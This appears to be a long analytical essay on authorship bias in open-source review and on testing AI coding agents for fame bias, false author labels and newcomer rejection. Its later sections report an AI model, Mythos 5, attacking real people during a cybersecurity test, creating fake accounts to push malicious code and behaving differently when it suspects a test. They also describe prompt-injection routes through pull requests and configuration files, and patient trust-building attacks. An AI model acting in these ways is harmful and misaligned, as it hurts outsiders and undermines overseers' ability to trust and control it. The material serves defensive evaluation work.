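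However, reverts don't explain most of the decline. If every good-faith newcomer who was reverted in 2007 had left, and the others had stayed at the 2006 rate, about 21% would still have been editing two months later, but only 11.7% were. Halfaker and colleagues found that deleted articles also drove people away, and that newcomers became less likely to stay each year even after accounting for rejections. The study is observational, so some newcomers who left after a revert might have left anyway.

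### Famous authors in peer review

Peer review allows better experiments, because a conference can hide authors' names from some of its reviewers. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports such an experiment at a computer science conference with 500 papers. The researchers randomly split the reviewers into two groups, showed only one group the authors' names and institutions, and assigned each paper to two reviewers from each group.

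The study used scores from reviewers who couldn't see authors' names to measure each paper's quality. Among reviewers who could see names, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers of similar quality, a top university by 1.58, and a top company by 2.10. If an unknown author's paper had a 25% chance of a positive review, an equally good one by a famous author would have about a 35% chance.

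Reviewers who could see authors' names also asked for fewer papers, 19.9 on average compared with 24.9 for those who could not, and leaned slightly towards papers from top universities and companies. This complicates the main result. Reviewers were more likely to get papers they had asked for, so the two groups may have differed in more than whether they saw the names.

Famous authors may have deserved some of the extra credit. Tomkins and colleagues counted authors as famous if they had published at least 100 papers, including three or more at earlier editions of the conference, which partly measures their track record. Pairs of reviewers who couldn't see names agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38), so an author's record might indicate quality that both reviewers had missed.

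An experiment by Okike and colleagues, which Tomkins and colleagues describe, avoids this problem. With an orthopaedics journal's cooperation, Okike's team sent reviewers an invented paper under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. The paper was reviewed by 119 people, and those who could see the names were significantly more favourable. They all read the same paper, so its quality can't explain the difference. This kind of preference hurts newcomers whenever reviewers have a fixed number of places to give out.

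### Gender and pull requests from outsiders

Author labels can also reveal characteristics unrelated to standing. In *Gender differences and bias in open source*, Terrell and colleagues (2017) matched about 1.4 million GitHub users to the gender listed on their Google+ profiles. Overall, projects merged 78.7% of women's pull requests and 74.6% of men's between 2010 and 2015.

The pattern was different for outsiders, people who were neither owners nor collaborators. Terrell and colleagues compared outsiders whose profiles made their gender obvious with those whose profiles had neither a photo nor a gendered name. Women's acceptance rate was 12.0% lower when their gender was visible, and men's was 3.8% lower. The researchers found little sign of such a gap among insiders, who probably knew each other.

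We can't attribute the full 12% to bias, because people who upload a photo may differ in other ways from people who don't. When Terrell and colleagues compared pull requests that were similar in other respects, men's acceptance rate was only 1.2% higher than women's when gender was visible, and the rates did not differ significantly when it was hidden. This is a small effect from a non-experimental study, but it appears where maintainers know the author least.

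### First-time contributors since 2025

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than two million pull requests and issues from 294 projects. It used earlier data to predict what would have happened in 2025 without widespread AI-assisted contribution. The merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than predicted, so if the predicted rate were 50%, the actual rate would be about 41%.

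The drop may reflect worse pull requests, so it doesn't measure how projects treated good newcomers. The group of one-time contributors also excludes newcomers who came back. And the analysis examines the effect of AI's arrival, not of the limits GitHub introduced in 2026.

Afroz and colleagues also read five years of emails between open source mentors. One mentor used to enjoy reviewing first pull requests full of mistakes, because they showed a real effort to learn. Another complained that AI now hides what a contributor hasn't understood. If so, reviewers can no longer tell what to teach, which makes reviewing newcomers' work less rewarding as well as more time-consuming.

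Raskin and colleagues found that only 4.1% of authors protested when maintainers closed or flagged their pull requests as slop. The low rate is some evidence that maintainers were usually right, but a beginner whose pull request is closed within hours without explanation may leave without protesting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a survey in which about 30% of people who had tried and failed to contribute said the experience had demotivated or discouraged them.

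GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can especially hurt first-time contributors who act in good faith. But no published study has compared how many good newcomers projects gained or kept before and after they adopted Vouch, capped pull requests, or limited them to collaborators, so we don't know how many good newcomers the 2026 rules have turned away.

### What a filter saves and loses

A project would need to find out how much review time a filter saves and how many good contributions it blocks. Suppose, for example, that a project receives 1,000 first pull requests, of which 200 are good. A filter that blocks 90% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones removes 720 bad and 60 good pull requests, or 780 in total. If each review takes half an hour, the project saves 390 hours and loses 60 good contributions.

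That is 6.5 hours saved for each good contribution lost, so the filter is worthwhile if a good first pull request is worth less than 6.5 hours of a maintainer's time. More generally, if a share *s* of pull requests is good, the filter blocks a share *b* of the bad ones and *g* of the good ones, and a review takes *h* hours, the break-even value is

*v* = *h* [ 1 + *b*(1 − *s*) / (*gs*) ]

The same filter can be sensible in one project and harmful in another:

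| Share of good work | Pull requests removed | Hours saved | Good ones lost | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 870 | 435 | 15 | 29 hours |
| 20% | 780 | 390 | 60 | 6.5 hours |
| 50% | 600 | 300 | 150 | 2 hours |
| 80% | 420 | 210 | 240 | 53 minutes |

Most first contributions are worth little by themselves. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but less than 2% of the commits. The bigger loss is that a few of them might have become maintainers. Suppose that a good first pull request is worth two hours immediately, and that one in 100 of the people who send one later becomes a maintainer. With 20% good work, the result depends on how much time that maintainer would give the project:

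| Hours from a future maintainer | Average value of a good first pull request | Net effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 hours | Gains 150 hours |
| 500 | 7 hours | Loses 30 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 hours | Loses 330 hours |

On average, the project loses 0.6 of a future maintainer because of the filter. The maintainers can easily overlook that loss because they never meet the person who would have joined, whereas they notice the 390 hours straight away.

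The best argument for the filter is that maintainers often can't read everything. Reviewing all 1,000 pull requests would take 500 hours. If the maintainers have only 110 hours, they can read 220 with or without the filter. A random 220 would include about 44 good ones, while the 220 that pass the filter include 140. The filter therefore raises a good newcomer's chance of getting a review from 22% to 70%, and newcomers as a group are better off.

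But random selection spreads rejections across everyone, while a filter based on something like account age rejects the same people each time. With random selection, a good newcomer who tries three times has a 53% chance of at least one review. A newcomer blocked by an account-age filter has no chance until the account is older.

The case for any filter is weaker when reviews take maintainers less time. If an agent does most of the checking and a maintainer spends only three minutes on each pull request, the break-even value in the original example falls from 6.5 hours to 39 minutes.

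### Authors whom nobody reads

Sorting a queue by track record makes it harder for unread authors to build one, and a minimum score can make it impossible. Suppose a harness shows an agent only text by authors who score at least 0.3, and newcomers start at 0.1. One good outcome would raise a newcomer to 0.4, but the agent never sees their work, so they stay at 0.1 whether they are always right or always wrong.

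The project also stops learning about newcomers as a group. If curl had stopped reading strangers' security reports in 2025, it could not have noticed how much those reports improved in 2026, and might still be using the old figures to justify its filter.

*The present and future of peer review* warns that minor biases at different points in a system can produce large disparities. In open source, a contributor might need someone to read their first pull request, merge it, reply to their next one, vouch for them and give them write access. If one person has 90% of another's chance at each step, they have 59% of the other's chance of getting through all five.

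### Ways in

Projects can limit this damage without reading everything, but every way in has a cost and gives someone an opportunity to abuse it:

| Way in | Main cost | How people could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Small first tasks | Time to choose and describe them | Agents complete them in bulk to build records |
| Reserved share of attention | A fixed number of review hours | False accounts crowd out honest newcomers |
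| Sponsorship | The sponsor's time and reputation | People trade or sell endorsements |
| Checks that ignore the author | Writing tests and running them safely | Attackers adjust their work until it passes |
| Appeal | A second look at each case | Agents appeal every rejection |

Checks that ignore the author are the best place to start, since a failing build or a duplicate is the same problem whoever sent it. Suppose the project runs automatic tests on the 780 blocked pull requests, and 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones pass. Maintainers then have 120 to read, which takes 60 hours and recovers 48 good contributions, or 1.25 hours per good contribution.

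Hiding names from human reviewers is less reliable. Tomkins and colleagues cite research in which software identified 40% to 50% of authors from anonymous papers. Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a study in which hiding names reduced prestige bias less than hoped and made reviewers disagree more. An author's track record can also be useful. A reasonable compromise is to run the tests first, then use that record only to decide how much more checking the work needs.

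Appeals take maintainers little time as long as most people with bad work don't appeal. If half of the contributors with good pull requests (30 of 60) appeal, along with 5% of those with bad ones (36 of 720), maintainers get 66 appeals. These take 33 hours and recover 30 good contributions, at 1.1 hours each. But if agents appeal on behalf of everyone with bad work, there are 750 appeals, and each good contribution takes 12.5 hours to recover. Projects should therefore require new evidence with an appeal, such as a test that fails without the change. They also need someone to answer appeals, which the Wikipedia bots didn't do.

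Small first tasks have become less useful as a test of people. Many projects label easy work "good first issue", but *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research showing that someone other than a newcomer often resolves these issues. An agent can now do many of them in minutes. Tasks that require contact with real users or unusual equipment, such as reproducing a bug on an old spreadsheet program, are harder to automate. GitHub points out that WordPress gives credit for this kind of work as well as for code, so newcomers can build a record there before any of their code is merged.

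Sponsorship suits people who need help more than they need a test. Wikipedia tried something close to it with the Teahouse, which *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) describes as a pilot project for supporting new editors. Someone without contacts may never find a sponsor, but a project can reduce this problem by assigning mentors to newcomers. Holding sponsors responsible for what their newcomers do discourages them from selling endorsements, but if the penalty is too harsh, they'll sponsor only their friends.

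Reserving a share of attention for blocked work is the most time-consuming way to recover good contributions. If maintainers read a random 5% of the blocked pull requests, they spend about 20 hours and find three good ones on average. False accounts can also flood the draw, so each person should get only one entry, which is easier to enforce with a personhood credential. But unlike the other remedies, the random sample gives the project an unbiased estimate of how much good work its filter is blocking, including work by people who would never have appealed, found a sponsor or thought of writing a test.

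## Testing whether an agent uses authorship well

A random sample of blocked pull requests doesn't show how the agent treats the authors it does read. An author swap test can.

### Running an author swap test

If the owner has told the agent to follow maintainers on function names, a comment asking to rename a function makes a good test case. Eight versions of the thread differ only in the comment's author label, which describes a maintainer or an outsider, with a good record on date code or none, and with 200,000 followers or 12. A ninth version with no label shows whether the agent gives extra weight to one author or less to the other.

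The order of the comments can distort the result. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) had models pick one of four meaningless labels, such as ZK or RV, and varied the order of the labels. Grok 3 picked whichever label came first in all 50 trials. The tester should therefore put the comment first, in the middle and last equally often under every author label.

Models also change their answers when nothing in the prompt has changed. In another of Satla and Nagaraj's tests, GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 both before and after they relabelled the answer options, but 11 of its answers changed. When they repeated the original prompt exactly, four answers changed. So an author swap test also needs exact repeats, or the tester will mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the author.

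The text itself can also reveal its author. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, used GPT-4o-mini to review ten scientific papers under invented authors. The model could identify who really wrote six of them, so the researchers had to reword the titles and abstracts before the test. For the same reason, a tester shouldn't use a famous engineer's real comments.

Howell and colleagues then collected 402,500 responses while varying the authors' names and universities. Papers from less prestigious universities got lower quality scores in every field. Showing any author cut the share of responses recommending rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. This estimate is uncertain despite the study's size, because only 500 of the 80,500 responses to each prompt came from the version without authors. If about 7% of those recommended rejection,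 the margin of error is roughly 2 points either way, although comparing each paper with and without authors may narrow it.

An author swap test can also find no bias because the agent hardly examines the work. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave two older open models 165 conference papers with no authors, with authors from top universities, and with authors from invented minor universities. One model's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 out of 10. But the two models found only 12% of the errors that Alharbi had planted in some of the papers, and they gave similar scores to accepted papers and to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected. The tester therefore has to include good and bad contributions and check whether the agent can distinguish them.

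### Four measures

Let *O*(*p*, *f*) be the share of runs in which the agent carries out an instruction from an author with permission *p* and fame *f*. The main measures are:

- **Permission gap:** the average of *O* for maintainers minus the average for outsiders. It should be large.
- **Fame gap:** *O*(outsider, famous) − *O*(outsider, unknown). It should be close to zero.
- **Newcomer rejection rate:** the share of good contributions from newcomers that the agent rejects or never reads. It should be low.
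- **False label success rate:** the share of runs in which the agent obeys an outsider who has typed somebody else's name or role into the comment. It should be close to zero.

The instruction has to be one that a maintainer is allowed to give. A request to publish the project's passwords would not measure the permission gap, because the agent should refuse it from everyone.

The tester should also run the false label test with phrases that don't name anybody. In Kumar and Chopra's study, the words "verified source" made some models change most of their correct answers.

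### Results for two invented agents

Suppose a tester runs two agents 200 times under each condition. Agent A ignores authors, and Agent B defers to fame. All the numbers are invented.

| What the agent did | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed an unknown maintainer | 120 | 110 |
| Obeyed a famous maintainer | 122 | 184 |
| Obeyed an unknown outsider | 119 | 24 |
| Obeyed a famous outsider | 121 | 168 |
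| Obeyed an unknown outsider who typed a famous maintainer's name | 120 | 138 |
| Rejected a good fix from an unknown newcomer | 16 | 90 |
| Rejected the same fix from a famous newcomer | 15 | 10 |
| Rejected the same fix from an unknown regular contributor | 17 | 86 |

For Agent B, the permission gap is (110 + 184)/400 − (24 + 168)/400 = 73.5% − 48%, or 25.5 points. Its fame gap is 84% − 12%, or 72 points. The full results are:

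| Measure | Target | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission gap | Large | 0.5 points | 25.5 points |
| Fame gap | Near zero | 1 point | 72 points |
| Newcomer rejection rate | Low | 8% | 45% |
| False label success rate | Near zero | 60% | 69% |

Agent A does well on fame and newcomers, so a tester who measured only bias would approve it. But it carries out 60% of strangers' instructions. False labels succeed just as often as ordinary requests from strangers, so the typed name makes no difference. Agent A doesn't check permission at all. The harness can fix much of this by blocking renames that no maintainer has asked for, though Agent A would still ignore maintainers about 40% of the time.

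Agent B's permission gap of 25.5 points is the average of a 43-point gap among unknown authors and an 8-point gap among famous ones. Permission therefore makes little difference when the author is famous, although the average alone suggests partial respect for permission. A tester who compared only a famous maintainer with an unknown outsider would have found a gap of 80 points and concluded that Agent B respects permission very well. The test therefore has to vary permission and fame separately.

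The last two rows of the first table explain Agent B's treatment of newcomers. It rejects good fixes from unknown regular contributors almost as often as those from unknown newcomers, so a good track record barely helps. Removing names and follower counts from the agent's input would stop famous outsiders from directing the work. But if the agent then treated everyone as unknown, it would still reject more than 40% of good fixes, so the project would also have to make it run tests before deciding.

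### Comparing trust with a known reliability

An agent can believe one author more than another without bias if the gap matches the difference in their records. To tell a justified gap from bias, the tester needs reports whose truth is known. If a share *r* of an author's reports is right and the agent gives them an average probability *q* of being right, the agent's error is *q* − *r*. Fame biases the agent if this error differs between famous and unknown authors with the same *r*.

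In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) ran a related test, Learn2Discern, on 13 models. A model first answers a numerical question, such as what percentage of Americans held some view in 1973. The prompt then attributes a figure between a third of the true value and three times it to a real news outlet, and the model answers again. The 132 outlets differ in popularity and in how reliable other researchers have rated them.

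Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models hardly distinguished reliable outlets from unreliable ones. When two outlets gave the same wrong figure for the same question, each model changed its answer more for the more reliable outlet only 51% or 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. Across all trials, the size of the change correlated at 0.03 with reliability and 0.07 with popularity. Both correlations are tiny, though Ashkinaze and colleagues accurately describe the models as relying on popularity about twice as much as reliability.

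An agent can fail here in two ways. It can misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge correctly and then not use that judgement. To tell these apart, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each outlet before answering again:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's rating of the outlet with the published rating | 0.41 |
| Size of the model's change with its own rating | 0.46 |
| Size of the model's change with the published rating | 0.09 |

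A perfect match would score 1, so the models had both problems, which need different remedies. If an agent misjudges the regular contributor's record, the harness can supply the actual counts. If it knows the record but ignores it, more data won't help, and the agent needs different instructions or training. Rating the outlet first improved the models' use of reliability, but only from almost nothing to 0.09.

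The models in this study are old, and the newest is GPT-5. The larger and newer ones were better at resisting false claims but no better at distinguishing sources, so we can't assume that current models distinguish them well.

### Supplying the track record

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, removed most of the guesswork by giving models the record directly. Two people in an invented village forecast the level of a river each week. A log shows that one was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The model then rates the probability of a claim that either the stronger or the weaker forecaster supports. The table gives the difference between the two ratings, in percentage points:

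| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The benchmark for the river forecasts is the beta score, which is 19/22 = 0.86 for the stronger forecaster and 11/22 = 0.50 for the weaker one. The ratings should therefore differ by about 36 points if a new forecast is otherwise as likely to be right as wrong. Sonnet's and Qwen's ratings come close to this difference, while GPT-5's and Llama's differ by only about half as much.

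GPT-5 seems to have misjudged the record rather than ignored it. When Guan asked how often the stronger forecaster had been right, GPT-5's average answer was 14.25 weeks. That record would give a forecaster a beta score of 0.69, 19 points above the weaker forecaster's score, which almost exactly matches the gap GPT-5 showed. Haiku correctly recalled 18 weeks but still fell 6 points short of the benchmark, so its smaller error was in how it used the record. These comparisons use averages and the results may partly be luck, but a project could diagnose its own agent in the same way.

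The other columns measure how much a forecasting record affects trust on other subjects. The models rated explanations of local events, such as whether a recurring fever came from goat pens or from spirits at a burial ground. Five of the six gave the good forecaster extra credit on natural causes, and none gave much on spiritual ones. Guan never reveals the true causes, so the right gap is unknown. DeepSeek's gap of 30 points looks high, since someone who predicts river levels well may not know much about fevers.

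A tester can determine whether an agent uses authorship well in software, where the outcomes are available. The tester invents two authors, each with a record of 18 good fixes out of 20, one in documentation and the other in date code. Both then report date bugs that the agent can't reproduce. If good documentation work barely predicts good bug reports in past project data, the agent should believe the author with the date-code record considerably more.

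The label should contain only the record, without the author's account of how they earned it. In some prompts in Guan's study, the stronger forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water. Sonnet's gap on natural causes fell from 22.9 points to 7.9, although the log was identical. That may be a sensible reaction, but an author could use a more flattering story to widen the gap.

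### Counting the authors an agent doesn't hear

An agent can judge authors fairly when it reads them and still be unfair overall if it declines to read some of them more often. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gave every source a reliability of 0.8 and the model could decline to hear a source. It declined 46% of the time when the prompt described the source as Black and 9% when it described the source as white. When it did listen, it trusted the Black source slightly more, at 0.85 compared with 0.81. With refusals counted, its average trust was lower for the Black source, at 0.69 compared with 0.78.

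A tester who looked only at completed ratings would have seen a small bias in favour of the Black source. The log for the date thread therefore has to record which comments the agent opened, and the newcomer rejection rate has to count unread contributions as rejections.

### Actions as well as ratings

An agent's changes to a project's code matter more than its ratings, though ratings are easy to collect. Satla and Nagaraj compared ratings with corrections by showing models a proposed answer and changing only its stated author. Across 40 model versions, models rated the same text an average of 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt said they had written it than when it named another model. All 34 versions tested on correcting wrong answers corrected every one, whichever author the prompt named.

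So a small effect on ratings needn't change behaviour. But 100% is the highest possible score, and the errors may have been too easy for the label to matter. On a set of public questions that left more room for mistakes, 18 model versions saw a wrong answer attributed either to the model itself or to another model. The label still made almost no difference to how often they then reached the right answer (0.1 points, with a margin of about 1.4 either way). Satla and Nagaraj suggest testing errors of increasing difficulty. In the date thread, an obvious crash and a mistake that appears only in certain time zones would make a good pair.

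A shift of 0.1 could still matter if an agent must choose between two fixes it rates almost equally. The tester can check this by counting how often a new label changes which fix the agent picks.

Behaviour can also be worse than an agent's stated judgement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked in replays of the test even when it said, in answer to a direct question, that attacking would harm real people. So an agent might correctly explain why a stranger can't order a release and still publish one. For each run, the tester should record which files the agent changed, which tests it ran, what messages it sent and what it asked the owner, and treat its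 explanation as a separate result.

Evidence in the prompt doesn't always protect an agent from bad advice. In Satla and Nagaraj's navigation test, a model had to find the best reward on a map. Even when the model could see every path and reward, adding a misleading route cut success from 136 to 100 of 192 attempts for Cohere's Command A and from 153 to 127 for GPT-4.1-mini. Comparing only good advice with bad wouldn't have shown how much of the difference was harm from the bad advice, so the test also needs runs with no advice. For the date thread, the tester should run the agent without the famous engineer's comment as well as with it under different labels.

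### Testing on live workflows

A simulated repository is safe and takes few resources to run, but it leaves out parts of the real system that determine whether an attack works. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates a temporary GitHub repository, runs a real agent workflow in it, checks what happened and deletes the repository. The paper compares the results with those of three simulators on 69 possible routes for prompt injection, 14 of which worked in the live system.

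| Simulator | Working attacks missed | False alarms | Agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 of 55 | 74% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 80% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 80% |

The agreement figures are misleading because a simulator that always predicts that the attack will fail agrees with 55 of the 69 live results, or 80%. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted failure every time. They missed attacks mainly because their simulated command line returned nothing where the real machine held a stored credential. AgentDojo raised false alarms because it didn't reproduce the restrictions that stopped some attacks in practice.

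The 71% isn't a general failure rate for simulators. Isbarov and colleagues deliberately included routes that depend on details of the live system, and nobody designed the three simulators to model GitHub's workflows. But those details also decide how much authority a stranger's text gets. The researchers delivered the same instructions in a pull request's description and in a configuration file that the pull request added. In 10 of 14 comparisons, the attack worked through the file and failed through the description, because the harness loaded the stranger's file as trusted project guidance. Testing only the model, with correct labels, would miss this completely. (Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the attacks through configuration files, so the model matters too.)

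Live tests also show a defence's drawbacks. In one comparison, ignoring pull requests from anyone outside a trusted list stopped all nine attacks. This was inevitable because all nine came from outsiders. The filter wouldn't affect a harmful file that someone had already merged, and it denied outside contributors an automatic review. A project should report the false label success rate and the newcomer rejection rate from the same live runs, because a filter can easily improve one by worsening the other.

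The repository needs to be isolated, with no real credentials and no access to other people's systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with open internet access. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### How many runs are enough

Five clean runs prove very little. If an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper end of the usual 95% interval for its true success rate is about

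3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

For the five runs that Isbarov and colleagues made of each attack, this is 43%, as they point out. A hundred clean runs lower it to 3.7%, and about 380 lower it to 1%. In AISI's incident, if each run had a 10 in 122 chance of going wrong, a tester who stopped after five runs would have seen no failures 65% of the time. The real rate differed between models, so for some of them five runs would have been even less informative.

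Showing that a gap is close to zero takes more runs than finding a large one. With 200 runs per label, Agent B's fame gap of 72 points has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it clearly exists. Agent A's gap of 1 point has a margin of nearly 10, so the true gap could be anywhere from −9 to 11. The tester would need about 2,050 runs per label to narrow that margin to 3 points. For an agent that obeys only 5% of strangers' instructions, the tester would need about 400, because its results vary less.

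These figures assume that the runs are independent, which they aren't if the tester repeats the same thread. In one part of Guan's study, each model saw four prompts about 300 times in total and gave nearly the same ratings every time. Fifty different threads with 40 runs each are therefore much better than one thread with 2,000 runs. Comparing the labels within each thread also helps, because it removes the effect of differences in how hard the bugs are.

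### When the model notices the test

An agent may behave better in a test because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each closed developer did best.

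An agent that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act on it, and the evidence on whether agents do is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. However, more obvious dangers may have prompted both the suspicion and the caution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagreed after the Mythos 5 incident about whether improved training or awareness of the test explained why newer models had behaved better.

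A tester can compare how often the agent mentions being tested during the swap test with how often it does so during ordinary work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a comparison. Similar rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

The test is better if it resembles real work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. A project can do something similar with its old issue threads by cutting each one off just before somebody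 acted, swapping the author labels and letting the new agent continue. The threads should be more recent than the model's training data, which may otherwise include the fix.

Replays can also give inaccurate predictions. In their worst prediction, Williams and colleagues estimated 1.7 cases of one kind of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, when the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real environment, including its tools. Replaying threads inside a live but isolated repository should reduce such errors.

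The tester should count a harmful action as a failure even if the agent reasoned that none of the situation was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend this because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated.

### Patient attackers

Testing whether an agent grows careless as an author's record improves requires a series of contributions, because a swap test on a single thread can't show it. The tester creates an author who sends 0, 18 or 98 useful fixes and then one harmful change, with something harmless standing in for the damage. The agent may reasonably spend less effort on the author's later typo corrections, but it should accept the harmful change no more often after 98 fixes than after none. Counting the tests the agent runs on each contribution gives an earlier warning, since checks may become rarer long before the agent accepts anything harmful.

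The comparison also needs an honest author who sends 98 small fixes and then a good change to the same part of the code. Without this control, an agent that rejects every ambitious change from a regular contributor would get a perfect score. The timing of the attack should also vary, so that nobody can train an agent to suspect the 99th contribution.

Running the full sequence 100 times takes 9,900 tasks. The tester can reduce this to 10 × 98 + 100 = 1,080 tasks by letting the agent work through ten different histories of 98 fixes, saving its memory and the repository after each history, and replaying the last step ten times from every saved state. The agent should process the early fixes itself. If the tester writes a history and pastes it in, the test leaves out any notes the agent would have made about how trustworthy the author is, and the attacker may exploit those notes.

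Some attackers will use many accounts. AISI (2026) reports that in its most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press a software maintainer to accept it. A tester can add one, three or ten new accounts that support the harmful change without evidence, and the agent's acceptance rate should stay the same. If each account instead attaches a different working test, the agent should become more confident, because it can check the tests no matter how many people are behind the accounts.

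In the last part of the test, after the attack, the tester uses the owner's account to tell the agent that the author was hostile. The agent should find the author's earlier contributions, check the ones that could do damage, and remove from its memory any claims that rest only on the author's word. It shouldn't delete all 98 fixes, since most work and other people's code may depend on them.
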